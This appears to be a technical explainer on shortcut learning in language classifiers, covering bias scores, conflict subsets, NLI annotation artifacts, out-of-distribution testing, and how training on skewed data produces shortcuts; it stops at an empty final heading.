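# Shortcut learning in language models: using bias scores to find the examples where shortcuts fail

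## What a shortcut is, and why ordinary test scores miss it

Shortcut learning happens when a machine-learning model learns a rule that works on data like its training data but is not the one its designers intended. In language tasks, the rule can rest on a single word or a pair of verbs. *Getting Sick After Seeing a Doctor?* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example: "I went to see the doctor. However, I was more seriously sick." The task is to decide whether the visit or the sickness came first. In most texts people fall sick and then see a doctor, but here "However" puts the visit before the worse sickness. A model that has learned only the usual order will get this example wrong but most other sentences about doctors right.

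The question in the example is about an event temporal relation: whether one event in a text happens before, after or at the same time as another, or whether the text leaves this unclear. The correct answer recorded for an example is its label. For the events "see" and "sick", in that order, the label is *before*. A pattern is any feature of the input that can be counted, such as the pair of event words here, the tenses of the two verbs, or the order in which the events are mentioned. Some invented counts will help define the remaining terms.

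| Training examples (invented) | before | after | same time or unclear | total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| with the pattern "see, sick" | 2 | 18 | 0 | 20 |
| all patterns together | 5,000 | 3,500 | 1,500 | 10,000 |

The majority label for the "see, sick" pattern is *after*, which accompanies it in 18 of 20 examples. A bias score measures how strongly a pattern is linked to a label. In its simplest form, it is the label's share of the examples with that pattern, here 90 percent for *after* and 10 percent for *before*. A label's base rate is its share of all training examples, whatever their pattern, and for *before* it is 50 percent. A conflict example is a test example whose correct label is unusual for its pattern. Fang and colleagues require at least that the correct label's bias score be lower than its base rate. The doctor sentence qualifies because its correct label, *before*, has a bias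 score of 10 percent and a base rate of 50 percent. The comparison with the base rate is needed because some labels are rare for every pattern. If *unclear* made up a tenth of the whole training set, finding it on a tenth of the "see, sick" examples would not be unusual.

The shortcut is the rule "answer *after* whenever the events are *see* and *sick*". Sickness tends to come before seeing the doctor, so a person who had to guess without the text would give the same answer. The rule is a shortcut because the task is to determine what happened in this text, and the rule gives the same answer whatever the text contains.

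### Why a random split hides it

The usual way to test a model is to collect one body of examples, shuffle it and set a part aside. The model trains on the rest, and its developers report the score on the part they kept back. Shuffling makes both parts samples from one distribution. Du, He and colleagues (2022), in their survey *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*, write the condition as

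P_train(X, Y) = P_test(X, Y),

where X is the input and Y the label. Since the two sides agree on inputs and labels jointly, they also agree on how often each label accompanies each pattern. If "see, sick" goes with *after* nine times in ten in the training part, it does so about nine times in ten in the test part too, give or take sampling error. The shortcut therefore scores about 90 percent on these pairs in both. Now take a second model that works out the order of events from the text and slips one time in ten. It also scores 90 percent, and nothing in the figure separates the two.

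A shuffled test catches overfitting, where a model fits its training examples so closely that it fails on fresh ones of the same kind, but it doesn't catch shortcuts. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives a toy example in which a small network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In every training picture, the stars were at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: go by shape, count the white pixels (moons are smaller), or go by position. All three also work on a shuffled test set, so the score can't show which one the network learned. The researchers discovered that it had learned position only when they broke the link between position and shape, and its accuracy fell to the level of guessing. Nothing in the training pictures marked shape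 as the right basis for an answer. The researchers brought that expectation themselves, and they acknowledge that which rule counts as intended is "in the eye of the beholder".

Shortcut learning is usually compared to the case of Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was responding to involuntary changes in the questioner's posture and face. Hans got 89 percent of answers right when he could see the questioner and 6 percent when he could not.

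### Two thirds right without the premise

The best-known demonstration in language comes from natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether a premise sentence entails a hypothesis sentence, contradicts it, or does neither. The label describes the relation between the two sentences, so the hypothesis alone should provide very little information about it.

Two datasets dominated work on the task. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced SNLI, the Stanford corpus of 570,000 pairs. Crowd workers were given an image caption as the premise and wrote three hypotheses: one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely false. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017) introduced MultiNLI, which used much the same writing instructions but took its premises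 from ten genres of written and spoken English. Only five of the genres appear in the training data. The matched test set draws on those five, and the mismatched test set draws on the other five.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, then trained and tested a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. The classifier, fastText, treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words and two-word sequences.

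| Accuracy, percent | SNLI | MultiNLI matched | MultiNLI mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| always giving the most frequent label | 34.3 | 35.4 | 35.2 |
| hypothesis-only classifier | 67.0 | 53.9 | 52.3 |

The clues probably come from habits the workers fell into because they had to write three sentences per caption quickly. For a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks to two men on a loading dock, the true hypothesis mentions "at least three people", the possible one adds that she is providing for her family, and the false one has her *not* taking money. Vague numbers, added purposes and negations recur across the dataset, each more often with one label than the others. Even the most telling words were fairly infrequent, so the 67 percent comes from many small cues together. Other datasets have the same problem. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) tested ten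 datasets and found that in six of them a hypothesis-only model did significantly better than always guessing the most frequent label.

A classifier of this sort is a partial-input model. Its accuracy shows how well a model could do on the dataset without the premise, but not how a model that sees both sentences reaches its answers. Gururangan and colleagues went on to argue that the leading NLI systems of the day relied heavily on the same cues. They based this on the systems' much lower scores on the examples their classifier got wrong.

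These datasets are about ten years old, and the classifier was simple even in 2018, but similar cues appear when language models write the hypotheses instead of crowd workers. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave the original SNLI instructions to GPT-4, Llama-2 70b and Mistral 7b and had them write the hypotheses. Hypothesis-only classifiers built on BERT, an older and smaller language model, reached between 86 and 96 percent accuracy on these datasets, compared with 72 percent on the human-written SNLI. A much simpler classifier passed 60 percent using only ten well-chosen words. In the GPT-4 version, 92 percent of the hypotheses containing the word "swimming" are contradictions, because saying that people are "swimming in a pool" is an easy way to contradict a caption in which they are doing something else. The three models date from 2023,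 and Proebsting and Poliak deliberately left their output unfiltered, so the figures may not carry over to newer models or a carefully curated dataset.

### Two senses of out-of-distribution

Test data from the same distribution as the training data can hide a shortcut, so the obvious remedy is to test on a different distribution. Researchers call this "out-of-distribution" testing, but they use the term in two senses that are easy to confuse.

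Out-of-distribution data can mean text from a new source, where the task stays the same but the writers, genre or vocabulary change. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), for example, treats formal book reviews and informal tweets as separate "environments" and aims for a model whose worst result across all such environments is as good as possible. The term can also mean a slice of the existing data in which a pattern and a label occur together in unusual proportions. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) treats these as separate lines of research, one on text from other domains and one on examples that go against a dataset's biases.

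Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, a study of image classifiers, turned the distinction into mathematics. Let *p* be the training distribution and *q* the test distribution, and let *z* stand for features that do not determine the label. Some of these features occur in only one of the two distributions; call that set S. Others occur in both but go with the labels in different proportions; T is the set of features that both distributions share. Then

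D_div = ½ ∫_S |p(z) − q(z)| dz

D_cor = ½ ∫_T √(p(z)·q(z)) · Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz

The first quantity, diversity shift, measures how much of the data consists of features that appear in only the training data or only the test data. The second, correlation shift, measures how much the labels differ between the two datasets for features they share. The square root in its formula gives rare features little weight. Both quantities lie between 0 and 1. A standard example of correlation shift is a set of red and green handwritten digits in which the relationship between colour and digit is reversed between training and test.

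A conflict subset is out-of-distribution in the second sense. Suppose we keep only the "see, sick" test examples whose label is *before*. The words are all familiar, so this selection adds no new feature. But the share of *after* for this pattern drops from 90 percent to zero, and the share of *before* rises from 10 percent to 100. Half the sum of those two changes is 0.9, close to the largest value possible. The formulas assume that each label is equally common overall in training and test, which may not hold for a conflict subset. The sentences still come from the same source as the rest of the test set, so if a model does badly on them, strange vocabulary or an unfamiliar genre is a less likely explanation.

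Keeping the senses apart matters in practice because data from a new source may contain the same shortcut. MultiNLI's mismatched test set, for example, contains only genres that were absent from the classifier's training data, yet the hypothesis-only score fell by just 1.6 points, from 53.9 to 52.3. The topics had changed, but the people writing the hypotheses were following much the same instructions.

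Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, tested this on models trained on SQuAD, a standard question-answering dataset. They ranked the models by accuracy on each of five other datasets commonly used as out-of-distribution tests. They also ranked them by how much their accuracy dropped from SQuAD validation examples that a known shortcut could solve to those it could not. They then compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two orderings agree completely and around 0 when they are unrelated. Averaged over the shortcuts, the τ with the shortcut ranking was only 0.09 for accuracy on NaturalQuestions and 0.25 for SearchQA, compared with 0.70 for plain accuracy on SQuAD's validation data.

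This is partly because the datasets share their shortcuts. When Štefánik and colleagues trained a model on SearchQA or on TriviaQA, another of the five, it lost about five times as much accuracy where the shortcuts failed as the model trained on SQuAD did. The 0.70 also limits the case against ordinary test scores, since for these models and these shortcuts, the models with better ordinary scores did tend to rely on shortcuts less. But an ordinary score can't show how much any one model relies on them, and measuring that requires splitting the data.

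### Conflict with counts, conflict with memory

Fang and colleagues call their examples "knowledge conflicts", but other researchers use that term for a clash between a text and a fact the model memorised earlier. In their example, a tester takes a passage stating that Yaccarino succeeded Elon Musk as CEO of Twitter, replaces her name with a random one, and asks who the CEO is. If the model still answers "Yaccarino", it has answered from memory and ignored the passage. This test doesn't involve counting anything in a training set.

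The same trick fails for events. Replacing "see" in the doctor sentence with another verb, such as "play", changes the meaning of the whole sentence, so the two versions can't be compared fairly. Fang and colleagues therefore leave the text alone and pick out existing examples whose label is rare for their pattern in the training data. They justify the borrowed name by arguing that language models usually learn such tendencies from a training corpus and even amplify them. That argument is reasonable for a model trained on the corpus in question, but much weaker for one that was not. GPT-3.5, which they prompted without training it on either of their datasets, did better on average on the conflict subsets of one of them, TORQUE, than on its evaluation set as a whole. An example can conflict with the training counts without conflicting with anything a given model has learned, so "conflict"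 here means conflict with training counts unless otherwise noted.

The method has five steps. The investigator first chooses patterns that a model might use as shortcuts, such as pairs of event words, pairs of tenses or the order in which a text mentions two events. The investigator then counts how often each label occurs with each pattern in the training data, which gives the pattern a bias score for each label. The third step is to use these scores to find the test examples whose correct label is unusual for their pattern, such as the doctor sentence. The fourth is to calculate the conflict gap, which is the difference between the model's score on the remaining test examples and its score on this conflict subset. A large gap fits the idea that the model uses the pattern, but the conflict examples may instead just be harder to understand. The last step is to test that explanation, for instance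 by changing the pattern without changing the correct answer and checking whether the model's answer changes.

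## How training produces shortcuts

A model can exploit a pattern only if the pattern appears with one label more often than with the others in the training data. These skews arise even when nobody wants them, and a model trained in the usual way learns the strongest ones early.

### How collecting data skews the counts

*Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple mathematical model of how a dataset becomes skewed. The model has two labels and an ideal supply of examples in which a pattern x appears equally often with each label. A collector draws examples from this supply one at a time. Whenever x appears with the unexpected label, the collector discards the example with probability r and draws another. For example, if x is the word "amazing" in film reviews and the collector discards some of the negative reviews containing it, "amazing" will appear mostly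 in positive reviews in the resulting dataset.

Take 200 examples with x, 100 for each label. All 100 with the expected label survive, along with about 100(1 − r) of the others. The expected label's share of the survivors, which is its bias score, is therefore

100 / (100 + 100(1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r).

| r | kept, expected label | kept, unexpected label | bias score, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 50.0 |
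| 0.5 | 100 | 50 | 66.7 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 10 | 90.9 |

Discarding nine unexpected examples in ten produces about the same skew as the invented "see, sick" counts.

The formula has no term for the size of the dataset, so collecting more data in the same way reduces the sampling error but doesn't remove the skew. With r = 0.5 and 100 examples containing the pattern, the observed share typically falls within about 5 points of 66.7 percent. With 10,000 examples, it typically falls within about half a point of 66.7 percent, so it doesn't move toward 50. Larger datasets also make slight skews easier to detect. Gardner and colleagues found many more words with a statistically detectable link to a label in all of SNLI than in a sample about a quarter of its size. Hiring more annotators helps to the extent that their habits differ and cancel out, but habits that come from shared instructions or a shared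 culture remain.

Gardner and colleagues claim only that the outcome is similar to drawing and discarding examples, not that annotators actually work this way. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* identifies three mechanisms that can link a pattern to a label, which are selection bias, including discarding; features that the label generates; and confounding, where a third factor influences both. SNLI's negations fit the second mechanism better than the first because the workers knew the label before they wrote the sentence. The "see, sick" skew can arise without annotators because it reflects the usual order of events. A model trained on the data can't distinguish these mechanisms if they produce the same counts.

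### Why the pattern comes first, and why the exceptions don't undo it

Developers usually train classifiers by minimising cross-entropy loss. The model gives each possible label a probability, and the loss on one example is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave the correct label. The loss is 0 if p is 1, 0.69 if p is 0.5 and 2.30 if p is 0.1. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, in the direction that most quickly lowers the average loss over the examples.

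In a hypothetical training set of 1,000 examples with two possible labels, each example contains a pattern that points to one of the labels. The pattern points to the right label in 900 examples and the wrong one in 100. One weight controls how strongly the pattern counts in favour of the label it points to. Each example pushes this weight up if the pattern points to the right label and down if it doesn't. The size of the push is the model's current error on that example, 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the right label. At the start, the model gives both labels a probability of 0.5 on every example, so 900 examples push the weight up by 0.5 and 100 push it down by 0.5, for an average upward push of 0.4 per example.

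A cue such as the word "However" might always indicate the right answer but occur in only 50 of the 1,000 examples. Its average push is then 50 × 0.5 / 1,000, or 0.025, so the pattern's weight initially grows 16 times as fast as the cue's. A detail that occurs in only one example gets an average push of 0.0005.

The model learns the pattern instead of the real task because the pattern is easier to detect. The pair "see, sick" can be read directly from the text, while a feature for "this text puts the visit first" usually has to be built from many words and their arrangement. The arithmetic alone doesn't explain the result, because a ready-made feature for the real task would be right every time and get a push of 0.5, more than the pattern's 0.4.

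The pattern's weight grows until the model assigns a probability of 0.9 to the label the pattern predicts. The weight then stops growing, because 900 examples each push it up by 0.1 and 100 each push it down by 0.9. *On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling* (2021) shows the resulting plateau in an experiment with small linear networks. Accuracy stayed for many training steps at exactly the level the misleading feature could achieve, although a perfect solution existed.

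| Stage | p, 900 ordinary examples | p, 100 exceptions | average loss | exceptions' share of loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.693 | 10% |
| pattern learned | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.325 | 71% |
| exceptions memorised | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.010 | 10% |

At the second stage, the model learns little more from the ordinary examples. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) makes the general point that gradients are very small on examples a network has already learned well, so those examples don't lead it to learn further features. Most of the remaining loss comes from the 100 exceptions, and the model can reduce it in two ways. It can learn to work out the order of events from the text, which fits all 1,000 examples, or it can learn something peculiar to each exception, such as a surname or an odd phrase, and attach the right label to that.

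If the model memorises each exception by the surname in it, it doesn't have to unlearn the pattern. Once the model's error on an exception is close to zero, that exception barely lowers the pattern's weight. The ordinary examples still raise the weight a little, so it can even grow. The model now gets every training example right, but a new exception doesn't contain a memorised surname, so the model follows the pattern and gets it wrong.

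In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment very similar to this one. They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples of 300 numbers each. One number was a shortcut that matched the label 90 percent of the time, another always matched it, and the other 298 were random noise. They multiplied the shortcut by ten so that the model would learn it faster. The model reached 100 percent accuracy on the training data, but it used the noise to fit the examples where the shortcut was wrong. On new examples, it scored about 90 percent where the shortcut was right and about 30 percent where it was wrong. It would have scored 100 percent on both if it had used only the number that always matched the label.

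*The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) shows that exceptions correct a shortcut if the model can't memorise them individually. In the experiment, the shortcut was right 90 percent of the time and easier to learn than the true feature. When the inputs contained no noise (details specific to single examples), the model learned the shortcut first, then shifted its weight to the true feature and classified new exceptions correctly. When noise was added, the model memorised the exceptions in its training data and got new ones wrong.

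Real text contains many details that a model could use to memorise examples. On MultiNLI, Bayat and colleagues report 82.4 percent average accuracy with ordinary training, but 67.9 percent on the worst-scoring group of examples. A training method designed to counteract memorisation raised accuracy on the worst group to 74.6 percent and lowered the average to 79.4 percent. This fits their account, but the method also gives more weight to hard examples in general, which could improve accuracy on the worst group for other reasons.

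### Evidence from language models

Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models*, looked for the same behaviour in BERT. They ranked the words in MultiNLI by a score that is higher when a word often appears with a label and when that label is more common among examples containing the word than in the whole dataset. The top 5 percent of words, which they called the head of the distribution, are mostly function words, punctuation, numbers and negations. They then used integrated gradients, which estimates how much each word contributed to a prediction, to find the most influential words in every training example.

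| Percent of training examples with a head word among the | MultiNLI | FEVER (fact-checking) |
|---|---|---|
| most influential word | 25.3 | 10.8 |
| two most influential words | 51.3 | 26.9 |
| three most influential words | 66.0 | 31.4 |

Du and colleagues read this as a strong preference for the head, but the percentages are weak evidence on their own. Function words and punctuation make up much of any text, so words picked at random would often come from the head too. The method also started from BERT's output, where each word's representation already contains information about its neighbours. A more telling result is that the most influential word was in the hypothesis in 76 to 96 percent of MultiNLI examples, depending on the label, although the hypothesis is usually the shorter of the two sentences.

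To find out when BERT learns shortcuts, one study split the MultiNLI training data into a half with strong shortcuts and a harder half, then trained on one after the other. When the shortcut half came first, validation accuracy rose quickly, then fell once training on the harder half began. The design is somewhat circular because the measure of shortcut strength depended partly on how closely the model's use of words after one pass through the data resembled its use at the end of training. The study had therefore sorted the examples partly by how early the model learned them.

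Their experiment with a planted shortcut avoids this problem. They put an unusual quotation mark at the start of the hypothesis in a tenth of the entailment examples and trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on the data. When they then added the mark to every hypothesis in a test set, the model answered *entailment* every time. On ordinary validation data it scored 82.0 percent, compared with 82.4 percent for a model trained without the planted mark. Since the mark was rare elsewhere in the data, the model had almost no exceptions to learn from.

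Natural skews are usually weaker than that. Gardner and colleagues tested whether they also affect a model's predictions, using ALBERT trained on SNLI and RoBERTa trained on RTE, a much smaller dataset for a similar task. They assigned each word that occurred at least 20 times to the label it was most strongly tied to, measured by a z-statistic. For each label, they picked the 50 words with the strongest ties and the 50 with the weakest. They then gave the model each word alone, once as the premise with an empty hypothesis and once as the hypothesis with an empty premise, and averaged the probability it gave the label.

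| Dataset and label | strongly tied words minus weakly tied words, percentage points |
|---|---|
| SNLI, entailment | +14.7 |
| SNLI, contradiction | +12.5 |
| SNLI, neutral | +7.9 |
| RTE, entailment | +2.2 |

Many of the strongly tied words are ordinary, such as "for" and "to" for neutral and "there" for entailment. Their link to the label is slight, but they occur so often that the models learned it anyway. Gardner and colleagues attribute the small effect on RTE to the dataset's size, about a hundredth of SNLI's, though the models used for the two datasets also differed. They acknowledge that a single word is a very unnatural input and that a model may treat the same word differently inside a sentence.

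Language models also learn simple statistics first during pretraining, when they learn from large amounts of text without task labels. *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers should study how models change during training, cites two findings from 2025. Michaelov and colleagues found that very early in training, the models' predictions follow the frequencies of single words. Chang and Bergen found that early in training, the network forms a part that predicts each word from the previous one. Both findings show the same order of learning as shortcut learning in labelled tasks, though neither is about such shortcuts.

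### Predictive features and available ones

Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to learn simple rules before, or instead of, complex ones. Researchers disagree about what "simple" means. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) lists several definitions from the literature on shortcuts, including ones based on the size and position of a feature in an image and on more abstract properties of the function a network computes.

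In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the label in the training data, from its availability, which is how easily the model can extract it from the input. They generated data from two features, a core feature that gave the right label 90 percent of the time and a shortcut that was right no more often. They raised the shortcut's availability by making it larger in the input, and compared each trained network with the statistically best classifier for the same data.

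When both features were equally reliable, networks relied more on the more available one. When the shortcut was 64 times as large as the core feature, they relied on it too much even though it was right only 85 percent of the time. The same happened with images where the shortcut was the colour of a large circle and the core feature was the colour of a small square. Deeper networks had a stronger bias.

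A bias score measures only predictivity, so two language patterns with the same score can differ in how likely a model is to use them. For example, a single word such as "not" is probably more available than a pair of tenses that the model has to find in two clauses and compare. Predictivity and availability are not fully independent, however. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026), a mathematical measure of availability increased as the shortcut became more strongly correlated with the true label.

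A model can also represent a pattern without using it as a shortcut. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) separates features that help determine the label when combined with others, such as the words two sentences share, from features that are irrelevant to it, such as stray exclamation marks. In small networks trained on synthetic data, features of the first kind remained easy to recover from the network's internal representation even after the researchers removed their correlation with the label. Irrelevant features became harder to recover as their correlation with the label weakened.

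### Data, loss or architecture

Researchers disagree about what causes simplicity bias. Hermann and colleagues conclude that shortcut bias is an inevitable consequence of nonlinear architectures. In their experiments, linear models had little shortcut bias, and adding one layer of nonlinear units produced it. They also support their conclusion with a theoretical analysis of very wide networks.

Puli and colleagues, however, found severe shortcut learning in a linear model. The two results are compatible because the data differed. Hermann and colleagues built their inputs from the two features alone, so a linear model had no noise it could use to memorise exceptions. Nonlinearity can evidently cause shortcut bias, but it isn't required.

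Puli and colleagues attribute shortcut learning to the cross-entropy loss. This loss never quite reaches zero, so training continues to widen the margin by which the model gets each example right. For a linear model that can fit its training data perfectly, this leads to the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. A shortcut ten times larger than the feature that predicts the label perfectly needs only a tenth of the weight to have the same effect, and using noise to fit the few examples where the shortcut fails adds little to the weights. They prove that the solution with the smallest weights depends more on the shortcut than on the perfect feature when these exceptions are few enough, the noise has enough dimensions and the shortcut is large enough. They then designed losses that push all margins towards the same value, and these reduced shortcut learning on several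 image and language tasks.

More recent evidence also suggests that the architecture contributes to simplicity bias. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), networks learned from pairs of pictures, a handwritten digit beside a more complex photograph, either of which was enough to predict the label. Networks with ReLU, the standard nonlinear function, relied mostly on the digit. Replacing ReLU could make them rely on either picture, so simplicity bias can't be an inevitable effect of gradient descent. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes the stronger claim that networks with random weights already favour simple functions before any training.

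*Position* suggests a third possibility, that networks may just learn whatever is disproportionately frequent in the data and have no bias toward simplicity itself. On this account, they learn simple patterns because nature, or the way people collect data, makes those patterns frequent. This is hard to rule out for natural text, but it doesn't explain the experiments in which Hermann and colleagues kept the frequencies fixed and changed only the size of a feature.

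A model can learn a shortcut only if some pattern in the training data is correlated with the label. The loss and the architecture also matter, since changing either one while keeping the data fixed can change what the model learns. Most experiments that isolate the loss or the architecture use synthetic data or images, and it is uncertain how much each contributes in large language models.

### Counterexamples, pretraining and model size

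More data from a skewed source leaves the bias score where it was, but it also brings more exceptions. In the worked example, 100,000 training examples would contain 10,000 exceptions, and memorising them one by one becomes a much bigger job. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, turn this idea into a formula. They treat learning as finding the shortest description of the training labels. For a rule p and N examples, the length that matters is

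L(p) + N · D(p),

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule and D(p) is the average number of extra bits needed per label because the rule is imperfect. A shortcut has a small L and a large D.

In the worked example, encoding each label takes an average of 0.469 bits with the shortcut and none with a perfect reading of the text. If the rule for reading the text takes 4,690 more bits to describe than the shortcut, the shortcut gives the shorter total description up to 10,000 examples, and the reading rule does beyond that. A more reliable shortcut stays shorter for more examples because it needs fewer bits per label.

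Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of handwritten digits whose colour served as the shortcut. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976 across their settings. However, more data did not always help. When they added a complicated watermark that predicted the label better than the digit did, networks with enough data switched from the digit to the watermark. Their theory assumes that each rule uses entirely separate features, which is rarely true of language.

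In the main study of counterexamples in language tasks, *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) examined the shortcut of answering *entailment* whenever the hypothesis reuses the premise's words. They found only 727 clear counterexamples among MultiNLI's 393,000 training examples. In these, every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise, but the premise doesn't entail the hypothesis. They tested models on HANS, a set of 30,000 pairs built from templates to expose this shortcut. For example, "The actors who advised the manager saw the tourists" doesn't entail "The manager saw the tourists".

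In a parallel test on paraphrases, they found 247 pairs in the Quora Question Pairs training data that use exactly the same words but differ in meaning. PAWS, the matching test set, contains many such pairs.

| Accuracy, percent | MultiNLI | HANS | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, no pretraining | 67.9 | 49.9 | 40.6 |
| BERT-base | 84.5 | 62.5 | 36.1 |
| BERT-large | 86.2 | 71.4 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa-base, ten times as much pretraining text | 87.4 | 74.1 | 42.6 |
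| RoBERTa-large | 89.1 | 77.1 | 39.5 |

Pretraining and model size both improved accuracy on HANS, where guessing gives 50 percent. Tu and colleagues then removed training examples that went against the shortcut, starting with those where the two sentences shared the most words. Once they had removed 6.4 percent, most pretrained models scored close to guessing on HANS, while removing the same number of examples at random did not have this effect. Pretraining had therefore helped the models learn more from the few counterexamples they saw, rather than teaching them to ignore word overlap. Under Marty and colleagues' theory, this is because a pretrained model already contains much of what the intended rule needs, so the rule takes fewer extra bits to describe.

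The models' accuracy on ordinary validation data levelled off after about three passes through the training data, but their accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. A developer who stops training when ordinary accuracy stops improving may stop before the model has learned from the exceptions.

The number of counterexamples needed depends on the pattern. The PAWS column shows almost no benefit from pretraining or size, although the Quora data also contained counterexamples. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on examples like those in each test set, accuracy on HANS quickly reached 100 percent, but accuracy on PAWS was hard to raise to 90 percent even with nearly 12,000 examples. The PAWS sentences are longer and have more complicated grammar than those in HANS.

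In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) further trained Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters that could already follow instructions. In the new training data, 10 or 90 percent of the examples followed a planted spurious pattern. In some datasets, for instance, an irrelevant date appeared only in the correct answers. Raising the share from 10 to 90 percent often lowered accuracy, most clearly when the examples with the pattern all had "no answer" as the correct response, but some results on arithmetic problems stayed level or improved.

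Models that learned by imitating correct answers did better on most questions about a document, with accuracies of roughly 40 to 48 percent, compared with 30 to 34 percent for models that learned from both preferred and rejected answers. The second group did better on arithmetic. Larger models seemed somewhat more robust overall, but Shuieh and colleagues call that result inconclusive.

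## Choosing the patterns to score

Before calculating bias scores, an evaluator has to decide which patterns to count. A text has almost unlimited countable features, most of them unrelated to the label. Candidates can come from knowledge of the task, a program that searches the data, or a language model that reads examples and proposes patterns.

### Four patterns for event order

Fang and colleagues used knowledge of the task to choose four patterns that people might expect to go with a particular order of events. They studied two datasets: TORQUE, which asks questions about the events in a passage, and MATRES, which labels the relation between pairs of events.

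In the "see, sick" example, the pattern is the pair of verbs. In TORQUE, arresting mostly comes after killing, and voting mostly comes before winning. One passage describes an Indian budget that a minister drew up, the new government has adopted and parliament is due to approve. The question is what will happen after the budget was drawn up, and the correct answer is "approve". In the training data, "draw" always comes before "adopt" and never before "approve", so a model that relies on verb pairs would answer "adopted".

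The pair of tenses is the grammatical forms of the two verbs, as tagged by a program. In one MATRES sentence, an official told something to ambassadors who had come to offer condolences. The correct label puts "told" after "offer", but a past tense paired with a base form like "offer" has that label only 27 percent of the time.

The order of mention is a useful cue because writers usually report events in the order they happened. One MATRES passage begins "Now events are doing the work for Schumer" and then mentions a topic raised in a debate the previous Saturday. The debate came first, although the text mentions it second. Fang and colleagues count a pair of events as a conflict if the order of mention differs from the order in which they happened, or if they happened at the same time.

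The grammatical link is the type of direct connection a parser finds between the two event words, or the absence of one. In "Castro said Gonzalez would travel with his current wife and their son", the clause with "travel" completes the verb "said". With this link, the label is *before* 66 percent of the time, *after* 32 percent and *equal* 2 percent. A conflict example would be "Castro said Gonzalez had travelled", where the label is *after*. Fang and colleagues list the first sentence as a conflict, but its correct label is *before*, the most common label in the scores they print beside it.

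Some of these patterns are much more specific than others. There are thousands of possible verb pairs, most of them rare, while the order of mention has only two values and applies to every pair of events. An example can also fit one pattern and violate another. In the doctor sentence, the verb pair suggests the wrong answer, but the order of mention suggests the right one.

### Searching the data for templates

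Patterns chosen by hand cover only what the evaluator already suspects. *ShortcutLens* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) instead searches exhaustively for templates in datasets of single sentences. A template is either one word or two words a fixed distance apart, where each word can be a specific word or any word of a given part of speech, such as any verb. For example, the template "The" and "will" with any one word between them matches "The men will all leave".

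The program lists every template that occurs in the data and counts how many examples each one matches, which Jin and colleagues call its coverage. It also calculates the share of those examples that carry the majority label, which they call productivity. This is the same as the majority label's bias score. The program drops templates that fall below the minimums the user sets, arranges the rest from general to specific, and groups those that differ only in words with similar meanings. A person then reads the templates and the matching sentences and decides which templates matter.

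One of the people who built SpaCE2021, a Chinese dataset for spatial reasoning, tried the program on it. To make the dataset, its creators took sentences from books, replaced location words such as "inside" with others, and had annotators judge whether the results still made sense. Nine models averaged 69 percent on the test set, compared with 54 percent for always choosing the more common label. Five templates met the minimums of 100 examples and 75 percent productivity.

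Four of the five patterns contained location words. For instance, 87 percent of the 143 examples with a noun followed by "left" had the same label. The fifth pattern was a numeral directly before the word for "in". All its matches in the test set had the same surrounding words, apparently because they were edited versions of one original sentence. An evaluator relying on knowledge of spatial language would probably not have thought of this pattern.

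In a second trial, a researcher examined CoLA, a dataset of English sentences labelled as grammatical or not. With minimums of 50 examples and 90 percent, two templates remained, both associated with the label *grammatical*. One consisted of a word such as "the" or "that", then any one word, then "will". It also matches the ungrammatical "The men will all".

The fixed minimum of 90 percent partly explains why both templates were for the *grammatical* label. About 69 percent of the sentences in CoLA's development set are grammatical, so a template for that label has to be only 21 points above the base rate to qualify, while a template for *ungrammatical* would have to be 59 points above.

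The templates also limit what the search can find. The program's English part-of-speech tags don't distinguish tenses, and the two words must be a fixed distance apart, so the search couldn't have found Fang and colleagues' tense pairs.

### Having a language model propose patterns

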